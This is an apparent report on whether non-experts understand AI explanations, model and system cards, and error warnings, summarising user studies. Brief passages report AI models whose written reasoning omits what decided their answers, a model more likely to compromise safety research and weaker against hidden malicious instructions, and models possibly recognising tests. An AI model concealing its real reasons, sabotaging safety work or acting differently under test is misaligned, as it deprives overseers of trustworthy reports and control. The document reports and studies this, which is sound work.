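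A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would flip the decision, such as "With two existing loans instead of four, your application would have succeeded." Dana can act on this, but she can't infer that her loans were the main reason for the refusal. It might also be true that "With an income €9,000 higher, your application would have succeeded." Her income had already added three points, so an input can appear in a counterfactual even though it counted in the applicant's favour.

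Readers can make a different mistake with charts. Dana's income moved her score by only three points because it is close to the average. But a chart might show her score ranging from 25 to 65 as her income varies, and from 33 to 56 as her loans vary, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that income mattered more to the decision.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, classified the questions that each kind of explanation can answer. For Dana, their classification works out roughly as follows:

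| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Chart of one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which input counted most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did having four loans lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would having fewer loans raise it? | No | Only for the change shown | Yes |
| What would get the loan approved? | No | Yes | Yes, if the curve reaches 50 |
| Does the same apply to other applicants? | No | No | No |

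All three explanations describe the system, not Dana's finances, so a change that raises her score won't necessarily make it easier for her to repay.

The benefits caseworker's list of factors is also a feature-importance explanation. Even in the plainest language, it can't show whether the recommendation would change if the claimant had moved once instead of three times.

### Filling the gaps

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about explanations of how an AI system handled a request for a higher credit card limit. All nine generally understood what each explanation showed. When the interviewers asked about something an explanation did not show, people usually answered from an assumption about how the explanation worked rather than saying they couldn't tell. All nine tried to rank the inputs from the charts, for instance by picking the steepest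 curve. Seven assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the most important ones, and four thought the feature-importance list showed which way to change an input.

People may still make such mistakes if a company puts every explanation on one screen. When the interviewers showed all three explanations together, the explanations could between them answer every question, but people tended to choose the one they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One person had ranked the inputs from the charts, then saw that the feature-importance list seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the charts were a valid way to rank inputs.

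A reader's opinion of an explanation won't reveal whether they have missed its limits. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people rated as easiest to understand the explanations whose contents they had read correctly but whose limits they had missed. They thought counterfactual explanations were harder to understand and short on detail, although researchers often praise them for their simplicity.

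### Predicting what the system will do

A person can understand an explanation and still know little about the system. The usual objective test of that knowledge is forward simulation, in which the person predicts the system's decisions on new cases. These predictions can be checked against what the system does, even when nobody knows what it should do. The test also resembles part of an overseer's job, because a regulator who can't predict which applicants a system will refuse is unlikely to notice in advance that it will refuse the wrong ones.

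The results need careful reading because people can predict well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. They can guess without an explanation that a university prefers high grades. If a system approves 90% of applications, someone who always answers "approve" will be right 90% of the time. A person may also learn to associate a pattern with an outcome without being able to say what the system is doing. Good predictions don't ensure good decisions, since a caseworker who correctly expects a refusal still has to judge whether it is fair.

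In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) hid the names of some inputs to deal with the problem of prior beliefs. They asked 199 people, most of whom knew little about algorithms, to study a system for graduate admissions that weighed fifteen attributes of each applicant. A control group saw only the list of attributes. The other four groups got an interface, which showed some of them how the system added up the attributes. Two of these groups could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. Everyone then answered twelve questions about what the system would do.

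| Interface | Average score out of 12 |
|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 |
| Fixed examples, with the sums shown | 6.0 |
| Adjustable details | 6.9 |
| Adjustable details, with the sums shown | 7.5 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces produced a significant improvement, but in their table the gain from fixed examples alone was not significant. People with adjustable details got about two more questions right than people with fixed examples, and took nearly five minutes longer. The researchers say participants used the interfaces to answer the questions. If the adjustable version was still open, some may have entered a test case and read off the result.

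People who were shown the system's calculations answered about one more question correctly, but they didn't feel that they understood the system any better. Perhaps seeing fifteen weighted attributes showed them how complicated it was. None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the system, and some participants objected to a machine making the final decision at all.

This is one of the more encouraging results for lay readers, but the system was simple and only added up weighted attributes. A later survey of experiments with users, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), found mixed evidence on whether interactive explanations improve understanding.

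### The illusion of understanding

People overrate their grasp of how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure they understand a bicycle until they have to explain how the pedals turn the wheel. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether AI explanations produce this illusion.

Their participants played private lenders looking at loan requests, each with an AI system's estimate of the risk of default. In the larger of two studies, 107 people recruited online rated their understanding of the system on a seven-point scale at five stages:

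| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After studying the predictions alone | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP explanations | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the system worked | 4.61 |
| After a test on its predictions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

The explanations made people feel better informed, and taking the test did not lower their confidence. But once they saw their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, this score suggests that they knew the answer to about one question in eight.

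Another 40 people took part while a moderator watched. They spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations, but answered only 2.85 questions correctly on average. Writing out how the system worked was enough to lower this group's ratings significantly. An agency could use this technique cheaply by asking a caseworker to write down what the system does before relying on it.

Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone who had seen only the predictions, so their study can't show whether the explanations improved people's knowledge. Other studies have compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't, with mixed results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), another survey, cites an experiment in which feature importance and counterfactuals both improved objective understanding. It also cites Hase and Bansal, who tested several methods and found that only one helped,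 and only with data in tables.

People can also find an explanation easier to understand yet score worse with it on a test. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people found an explanation of the system's actual workings easier to understand than a SHAP-style list, but they scored higher on the test of understanding when given the list. The 2024 survey reports that novices benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason.

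### House prices and a misleading measure

More recently, researchers have tried to improve the explanations themselves. A counterfactual normally gives one exact alternative, so Dana learns the outcome for an income €9,000 higher, but not for one €8,000 or €15,000 higher. An interval counterfactual instead gives a range for each input, which may convey more about how the system behaves. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*.

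One study randomly assigned 236 people to see no explanation, feature importance, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Each person completed three blocks of tasks on Dutch house prices. In the first, they saw details of 20 houses, along with the AI system's estimate and any explanation, and guessed each house's true price. In the second, they saw only the details of 20 more houses, and guessed both the true price and the system's estimate. In the third, they chose whether to use the system's estimate or their own for each of 30 houses, and choosing well improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

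Röber and colleagues report that their results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" for both understanding and demonstrated trust. The evidence for understanding comes from the first block, where people with interval counterfactuals guessed closer to the true prices than people without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations on a transformed scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, a typical guess in the interval group would be better than about 56% of guesses in the control group.

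That is a small advantage, and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The single-point group improved by 0.12 standard deviations, which just missed statistical significance, and the feature-importance group improved by 0.10.

The measure is also a doubtful test of understanding. Everyone in the first block could see the system's estimate, and in the third block people generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the system. Someone who moved their guess towards the system's estimate would therefore tend to get closer to the true price, whether or not they understood how the system had produced the estimate, so the interval group's lower error might come from trust rather than understanding.

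In the second block, people had to predict the system's estimates without seeing them, so this was the forward simulation test. The four groups did not differ significantly. People who had seen explanations for 20 houses, and more as feedback during the test, predicted the system no better than people who had seen none.

The result on trust is firmer. People with interval counterfactuals chose the system's estimate more often than the control group did, although this difference disappeared when three of the ten details about a house were missing. More reliance was probably good in this experiment, since the system's estimates were usually the better ones. The researchers didn't vary the system's accuracy, so they couldn't test whether the explanations would also lead people to rely too much on a less accurate system.

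### When the explanation is partly wrong

The examples so far have assumed that an explanation is accurate, but SHAP and similar methods approximate complicated systems, and two methods can explain the same decision differently. Dana has no way to check whether her loans really lowered her score by 12 points. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how people's predictions change as explanations become less accurate.

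To control accuracy exactly, the researchers invented both the data and the AI system. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw wavy lines that the supposed system sorted into two classes. A line belonged to class A if it contained a particular kind of peak and to class B if it contained a matching valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made the important one hard to spot, so an explanation highlighted the part of the line that determined its class. For one group, the highlight covered exactly the right part. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place.

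People practised on 20 lines, with feedback, then predicted the system's classification of 20 more. Guessing would give 50%, so the table also shows scores corrected for guessing.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | After correction for guessing | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 38% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 25% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 9% | 4 of 50 |
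| 55% | 52.5% | 5% | 2 of 48 |

With 70% overlap, the explanation had lost most of its value, and making it even less accurate had little further effect. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance, so the experiment can't show how much inaccuracy people can tolerate. The percentages also don't apply to real explanations, which can be wrong in other ways, such as highlighting ten irrelevant things as well as the relevant one.

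Even with perfect explanations, many people predicted the system poorly. Of the 51 people who saw these explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the lines correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance, so few people scored close to the average of 69%. When the researchers asked what pattern the system used, some people wrote only about the coloured highlighting, so they may not have realised that it was meant to draw their attention to the shape of the line.

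Answers to the same question showed a weakness of forward simulation. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the nine may have understood more than they could express, because a squiggle is hard to describe in words. Even so, an official who predicts a system well but explains it wrongly could mislead a legislator who asks how it works.

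People's ratings of their own understanding did little to reveal poor explanations. With perfect highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% and 55% overlap, people's predictions were close to guesswork, but 40% and 37% still agreed. Baer and colleagues found that ratings were related to accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and then mainly among people who predicted well. Overseers who can't verify an explanation therefore can't assume that they will feel confused when it is wrong.

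### Telling readers what they can't conclude

After their interviews, Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot meant to catch unsupported conclusions. Suppose Dana is looking at the chart for her loans and asks which input mattered most. The chatbot identifies her question and checks it against a prepared description of what such charts can and cannot show. It replies that the chart shows how her score would change with the number of loans, but not how much the loans contributed to her current score. It then displays a feature-importance list and explains why the list answers her question. Conventional software calculates the list, and the language model handles only the conversation, which reduces the risk of invented figures.

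The researchers tested this with 316 people, most of whom had little familiarity with AI systems. Some worked with feature-importance lists and others with charts. Within each group, a third saw only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another third could also talk to a reduced version of the chatbot, which pointed out unsupported conclusions but didn't supply the missing information. The rest used the full version.

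Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation supported an answer to only four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Questions | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Limits pointed out and missing information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the feature-importance list | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
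| Not answerable from the list | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Not answerable from the chart | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Without help, people who saw a chart recognised only about one in six of the questions that it lacked the information to answer. An ordinary comprehension test covers only what an explanation contains, so it would have missed nearly all of these failures.

The full chatbot raised recognition by 37 points for lists and 44 for charts, more than any gain from plainer wording. Scores on the answerable questions also rose, so people hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. The paper reports overall list scores of 49.3% without help and 76.0% with the full chatbot, but its table implies 44.3% and 71.6%. The gain is about 27 points either way.

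The chatbot may help less outside the laboratory. Its prepared descriptions included the mistakes people had made in the interviews, and the final test asked about many of the same mistakes. People with a chatbot also had to ask it at least five questions about each of two practice applicants, and they spent about six minutes longer on the study. A page of worked examples might have taught them as much in that time, but the researchers did not include one. They also tested people straight afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether a caseworker would remember the lesson a month later.

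Still, the explanation people saw couldn't answer over three quarters of the questions they typed to the chatbot. This suggests the test concerned things people wanted to know. A bank could start by adding a sentence to Dana's list: "This does not show whether having fewer loans would raise your score." Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that a second sentence saying where to find out would help more.

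Readers' ratings again barely reflected the improvement. People who had used the full chatbot didn't rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand than people without it did. People who were told the limits of the feature-importance list, but not given the missing information, rated the list as less detailed. They were right, but a company that judged explanations by customer satisfaction might remove the warning.

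### Explanations that another AI writes

A language model can also describe a chart in words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts, each explaining an AI system that did a task such as estimating credit risk or finding faults in circuit boards. Each person saw every chart twice, once without a text and once with a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The text covered what the system did, how to read the chart and what the chart showed in this case.

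With the text, people rated their understanding of how the model worked 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale. Their trust in its prediction rose by 0.26 points. Only 75 people passed every attention check, but their results were similar. The increase in perceived understanding appeared with all seven charts and was largest among people who seldom used such tools.

Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the systems better. They acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, and there are some signs of this in their study. People spent only about 5% longer on a page when it included the text, a difference that could be due to chance, so many of them presumably skimmed it. The researchers had also told the language model to end with how the system helps its users, including any improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards ended by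 saying that similar charts had helped inspectors detect 93% of defects, up from 82%. A reader who saw that figure could sensibly trust the system more without understanding the chart.

In the Chromik study, a similar increase disappeared once people saw their test results, so this one might not last either. The text can also add errors, since the language model may misdescribe the chart, which may itself misrepresent the system. Fluent text would probably make errors in the chart harder to notice.

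### Can a model explain itself?

Many AI systems are now language models, which can give reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences that lay readers can easily understand. Suppose a benefits office uses such a model, and it writes that it recommends refusing a claim because the claimant's income statements don't match. The model produces this sentence the same way it produces any other text, by generating likely words, and nothing guarantees that the sentence describes the process that led to the recommendation. A method like SHAP at least calculates its figures from the system's behavior, by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output.

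Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. They can test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it does, a faithful account should mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and the rates may be quite different for current ones. But the result shows that a model can give a coherent account of its reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer. An overseer should therefore investigate if a model's stated reasons include something improper, but shouldn't take acceptable reasons as proof that nothing improper influenced the answer.

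The benefits office can check some reasons directly. It could run the claim again with matching income statements and everything else unchanged. If the model still recommends refusal, the mismatch wasn't decisive, even if the explanation included it. The office could then change the number of addresses from three to one and see whether the recommendation changes. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the office would need to run each version several times. A caseworker can understand the result without training in machine learning, but needs software that allows the experiment.

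## Can non-experts use model cards and system cards?

No published study appears to have tested whether lay readers understand the system cards that developers release with their most capable models. Researchers have studied shorter and simpler documents about AI, which lay readers generally find easier to use. In one experiment, lay readers wrote better-argued emails after reading a short card than after reading a full report. Clearer writing would probably help readers of system cards too, but it can't supply results that a developer withholds or strengthen a conclusion the evidence doesn't support.

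### From a short card to a two-hour read

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card, a short document with fixed headings, in a paper posted in 2018 and published in 2019. Google's web page *Model Cards* lists questions that a lay reader might well ask, such as when a model performs best and whether it has blind spots. The example on the page is harder to follow. The card for a model that identifies dog breeds might specify that it uses a "convolutional neural network that outputs bounding boxes". In everyday language, the model is a type of software that works well on images, and it draws a rectangle around each dog.

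Model cards have spread widely, but developers often leave out the risks, which are what an overseer most needs to know. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 14% of the cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated text from other cards word for word. The collection contained about 2,700 distinct risk sections.

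The problem with system cards, by contrast, is their length. In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and related material for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, published in the newsletter Free Systems. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which takes just over two hours to read at 240 words a minute. The whole collection would take 33 hours at that speed. Anthropic's cards were the longest on average.

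Developers don't agree on how much to publish. In his post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that both companies mentioned tests without publishing the results. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's shorter card "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. A legislator's aide would presumably prefer a shorter card, but a specialist may need the omitted details to check the developer's conclusions.

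Even specialists need help with the longest documents. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* is mostly about working out the argument of one section of Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026.

An aide who reads two system cards from start to finish might still be unable to compare the models. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers run different tests, and may use different settings even when they report the same test. Some cards are mostly about abilities and others mostly about safety. The team tried to fit the most useful parts of each onto something the size of a Pokémon card, but a better layout can't make scores comparable if the developers measured them differently.

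### What the executive summary explains

Most lay readers will probably stop at the executive summary. The one in Anthropic's September card opens clearly, explaining that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but that Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. This is important for an aide to know, because a law that covered only the product on general sale would miss the version with fewer safeguards.

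The summary also explains CB-1 and CB-2, the company's labels for two kinds of threat from chemical and biological weapons. But it doesn't define "alignment risks", "low" or "critical severity jailbreak", and it names several tests without describing them. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. An aide can't judge whether a result is reassuring without knowing which jailbreaks count as critical, or how long the testers spent looking for them.

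Perhaps the writers defined the codes because a code like "CB-1" obviously needs a definition. "Low" and "alignment" look like ordinary English, so a specialist can easily forget that lay readers need them defined too.

Some summaries also assume that readers know an earlier card. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote in its summary for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". This is efficient for someone who has read the Fable 5 card, but anyone else has to find it. An early copy would have confused them because its summary described the risk as "low", which Anthropic later corrected to "very low".

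Anthropic seems to have used the same method in the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. One heading in Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, is "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", which means that the card describes the change since the last assessment. In another heading, he accuses the company of "gaslighting" readers about "Autonomy Threat Model 2", Anthropic's name for the risks from AI systems that automate research. A lay reader who turned to the commentary for help would therefore need a glossary for it too.

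### Readers' opinions of simpler cards

Researchers who study AI documents have mostly asked people for their opinions of the documents. In 2022, a team at the software companies Tableau and Salesforce and the AI company Hugging Face built an interactive model card for a model that classified sentences as positive or negative in tone. Readers could type in their own sentence and see how the model classified it.

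Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues showed a standard model card to ten experts before building the prototype described in *Interactive Model Cards*. All ten doubted that an analyst without technical training would understand the card or know how to act on it. Many objected to a description of the training data as "fairly neutral", and one asked what that meant. The phrase gives the reader almost no information, even though it contains no jargon and would score well on a readability formula.

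The team then interviewed 20 analysts for an hour each. Each analyst explored the standard card, watched a demonstration of the interactive one and then tried it. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and fifteen expected to use it in their daily work, although four felt it contained too much.

The study measured perceived understanding and preference but did not test comprehension. Its design also favoured the interactive card, which the researchers demonstrated and had written with less jargon and a bulleted summary. Not all the analysts were typical lay readers. Crisan and colleagues had excluded people with university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science, but their table lists 11 of the 20 as having advanced or expert proficiency in machine learning or data science. One worked as a machine learning developer.

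In one interview, an expert thought the model performed well on a subset of the data, but changed their mind after noticing how few examples the result was based on. So the team made the prototype warn readers whenever a subset was very small. A system card could give a similar warning when a percentage is based on only a few dozen tests, since lay readers are even less likely than experts to check the sample size.

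Bracamonte and colleagues also tested shorter and longer model cards with non-experts in 2023. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants found the longer versions less understandable, but that the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy to them. These findings concern perceived understanding and trust. A company that cared mainly about trust could use them to justify publishing the longer card, even though readers found it harder to understand.

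Readers can like an attractive design whether or not its content is right. *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) presents an interactive map of 138 uses of facial recognition, with the benefits and risks of each and ways to reduce the risks. In the study, 140 people who resembled the US population in age, sex and ethnicity compared the Atlas with a map-like view of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. They found the Atlas easier to use, better looking and more balanced.

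The Atlas study measured usability, appearance and how helpful people found the tool, but not what they learned from it. A language model wrote the descriptions, and reviewers judged 7% of the risks and 18% of the benefits to be incorrect. If errors like these remained in the finished map, the tool could still score highly on usability.

The newest project, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), gathers test results for 5,816 models and displays them in two views. The research view, for specialists, lists the settings needed to repeat a test. The summary view, for regulators and other non-technical readers, explains what the test measures, its main weakness and who it is for. Where the settings are missing, it shows the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

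The team interviewed 12 technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The feedback was generally positive, and one policy specialist was impressed by how much time the cards saved. But the team did not measure the time saved or test comprehension, and it has yet to carry out its planned systematic study of usability.

### Better emails about a supermarket camera

Only a few studies have asked people to use an AI document. The most relevant, by Bogucka and colleagues, tested the Impact Assessment Card, which lists an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and data in short phrases. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public.

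Each person read a card about one AI system and a longer report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at a supermarket checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, members of the public wrote an email thanking whoever had installed the system or asking them to remove it, and gave their reasons. Two of the researchers then rated each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read.

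| Members of the public | With the report | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the email (1 to 5) | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Average number of arguments | 1.57 | 2.34 |
| Average time to read and write | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 49 | 63 |
| Preferred it for the task | 30% | 70% |

The one-point improvement is large. Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than developers and compliance experts who had the report, who averaged 2.17 and 2.31. An early version of the card had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11, which isn't especially easy to read, so the card's layout and brevity probably helped more than its vocabulary did.

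The study measured speed, usability, preference and the quality of an argument written in an email. A good argument is some evidence of understanding, because the writer has to select facts and connect them to a decision. But to earn top marks, an email had to give varied arguments on matters such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards, which the card presented under clear headings. The five rating criteria that the researchers list do not include accuracy. If a card listed "false matches" as a risk and "regular audits" as the safeguard, someone who copied both into an email might score well even if they wrongly believed that audits prevent every false match.

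Bogucka and colleagues also wrote the report to cover the same content as the card in more words, so the card's readers missed few important facts. But a developer that reduced a 200-page system card to a single card would have to leave out nearly everything. A supermarket camera is also much easier to imagine than a model that deliberately fails a test. The researchers don't regard the card as a replacement for a detailed report. They also made a card for a system that helps allocate housing benefit, which is closer to the caseworker's job, but they didn't include it in their experiment.

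In another experiment, Rao and colleagues asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two AI models for a task in the media industry. People gave better reasons for their choice with a structured report on each model's risks than with an ordinary model card, and they preferred the report. They were also more cautious with the report, which is an improvement only if they were not cautious enough before. The study did not measure whether people understood the risks correctly.

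There is some evidence on how well non-experts understand one small part of a model card, the confusion matrix, which is a table that counts a system's right and wrong decisions by type. For a system that detects benefit fraud, it would show how many honest claimants the system flagged and how many fraudulent ones it missed. Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a redesigned matrix significantly improved non-experts' comprehension. The redesign put the technical terms in context and added a flow chart showing the order in which to read the numbers. This fits the medical trials, in which people also gained most when a writer dealt with terms they didn't know. In a benefits office, for example, "honest claimants flagged" would probably work better than "false positives".

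### When the wording isn't the problem

If Anthropic rewrote its August 2026 risk report so that every legislator understood it, they would learn that the company considered the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. They still wouldn't know how well the evidence supported that rating.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the evidence on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of the safeguards or the way Anthropic had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

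This difference matters to anyone regulating the next model. A low risk rating may be out of date as soon as a more capable model arrives if it depends on the current model being too limited to do much harm, but it is more likely to last if it depends on safeguards that work well. A legislator who reads only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference.

The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A lay reader could therefore have understood the public report fully and still formed too favourable a view. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

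In its November review of the risks from AI that automates research, METR endorsed the "low" rating but thought the models might plausibly have passed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's evaluators saw extensive private data for a companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

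That may be a good reason to keep the details secret, but outsiders have to trust METR on much of its assessment. METR did include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table lets lay readers see what kinds of evidence are missing, something most system cards don't offer.

Omissions can be serious in ordinary model cards too. Brooks, Huang and Mace, in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, describe an AI model trained on a public collection of 400 million captioned images. A 2023 study found child sexual abuse material in the collection, but the model's card did not mention this or link to the study. It warned only that the data was "uncurated" and could include disturbing content. People downloaded the model more than a million times in September 2024 alone. Replacing "uncurated" with plainer words, such as "nobody checked these images", would still not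 tell readers what the study had found.

A developer can also publish a worrying result where few people will notice it. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, in UK government tests described in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The model was also worse than before at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs and at handling the risk of self-harm. The researchers thought Anthropic had given these declines little prominence beneath a reassuring headline, and they found similar declines in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5.

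"Seven times more likely" is hard to judge without the starting rate, which Simula's article doesn't give. But it is clearly an increase, and someone who read only a reassuring summary would not know to ask about it.

Outsiders cannot check some results. According to Simula, several of Anthropic's strongest test scores depended on private testing methods, very large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public could not use. The institute found this practice throughout the industry, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about how its models compared with theirs. Anthropic also disclosed more about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, though it had stopped disclosing some details.

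The same problem is common outside the system cards. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their collection lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. A lay reader who sees a single score therefore has little reason to assume another tester would get the same one.

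### Separate layers for different readers

If one document can't serve both an aide and an evaluator, a developer could write two. Brooks and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies also publish a "policy model card" in plain language. The US standards agency, NIST, would design a template with headings for a model's purpose, data, performance, limitations, effects on society, and foreign competitors. The proposal includes a sample rewrite of part of Meta's card for Llama 3.1, but no test with readers.

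The sample shows how easily a plain version can lose information. Meta's card described an "auto-regressive language model" trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, and more than 25 million synthetic examples. According to the card, further training was meant to make the model helpful and safe. The rewrite omits both figures and the aim of safety. It also says that humans do not manually monitor the basic training, which was not in the quoted passages, and replaces some of the jargon with an explanation of grammar that mentions word stems and "a pronoun and its antecedent".

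A version that keeps the facts need not be longer or harder:

> Llama 3.1 writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Meta first trained it on about 15 trillion such pieces from public sources, none newer than December 2023. Meta then trained it to be more helpful and safer, using people's judgments of its answers and more examples, including over 25 million that computers had generated.

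Even this version leaves out what a legislator is likely to ask, such as what the model does when someone asks for help with a crime. Bogucka and colleagues cite research by Kawakami and colleagues, which also found that the technical details in documents about AI often didn't match the decisions that regulators and civil society groups had to make. A short layer for overseers should therefore start from those decisions, and may have little in common with the opening pages of the technical document.

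There is a good case for leaving the full system card to experts. They need exact settings, technical terms and long tables to find errors, and simplifying the only public version could make the developer's claims harder to check. Simula's researchers found the safety declines in Mythos 5 because the card included the results. Changing the format for each reader also has drawbacks. One expert in the study by Crisan and colleagues insisted that model cards should stay standardised, and that any interactive parts should look different because they are more subjective.

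Non-experts will still read at least the summaries, and journalists will quote them, so the summaries need to be accurate and understandable. Anthropic already offers a shorter version in its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages with a summary table for each model. In the table for Claude Opus 4.7, however, the entry on test results for the model's abilities only refers readers to Section 8 of the system card, so they still have to open the system card to find those results.

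Layers, like other summaries, can leave people knowing less about whatever the writer omitted. Reuel and colleagues reduce this danger in ways that developers could copy. Their summary and detailed views draw on the same record, so the short version can't contradict the long one. The summary view also marks missing information, and readers can trace a headline score to the test behind it. For example, an apparent 99.4% on a mathematics test called MATH comes from one part of a smaller version of that test.

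A system card could make safety claims just as easy to trace. On page 68 of its August risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The short layer could mention this beside the risk rating and link to the page, so that an aide would know what to show a specialist.

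## Do warnings about AI errors work?

Most people who use a chatbot have seen a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but there is little evidence that it changes what they do. Longer explanations of the risks have made people trust AI less, but haven't made them surer about when to rely on it. The clearest success comes from web browsers, where redesigning a warning led far more people to turn back from a risky page, though most of them probably still didn't understand the danger.

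### Five steps from a warning to a check

A chatbot user who asks about a medicine's dose must complete five steps before the warning in small print under the answer helps them.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Notice the warning | They look only at the answer |
| Read it | They recognise the usual small print and skip it |
| Understand it | They think "mistakes" means spelling, not a wrong dose |
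| Believe it applies | The answer is fluent and detailed, so they assume it is one of the right ones |
| Act on it | They don't know how to check the dose, or have no time |

If 80% of the people who reach each of the five steps get through it, only 0.8^5, or 33%, will check the answer. Perfectly clear wording would get everyone through the third step and raise the share to 0.8^4, or 41%.

Checking can also fail, for instance if the AI gives a wrong dose and the user finds a website with the same error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, therefore distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. They treat scepticism as separate from both, since people can doubt an answer and use it anyway. Nearly all the experiments they reviewed measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured these earlier steps, so it is often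 hard to tell at which step a warning failed.

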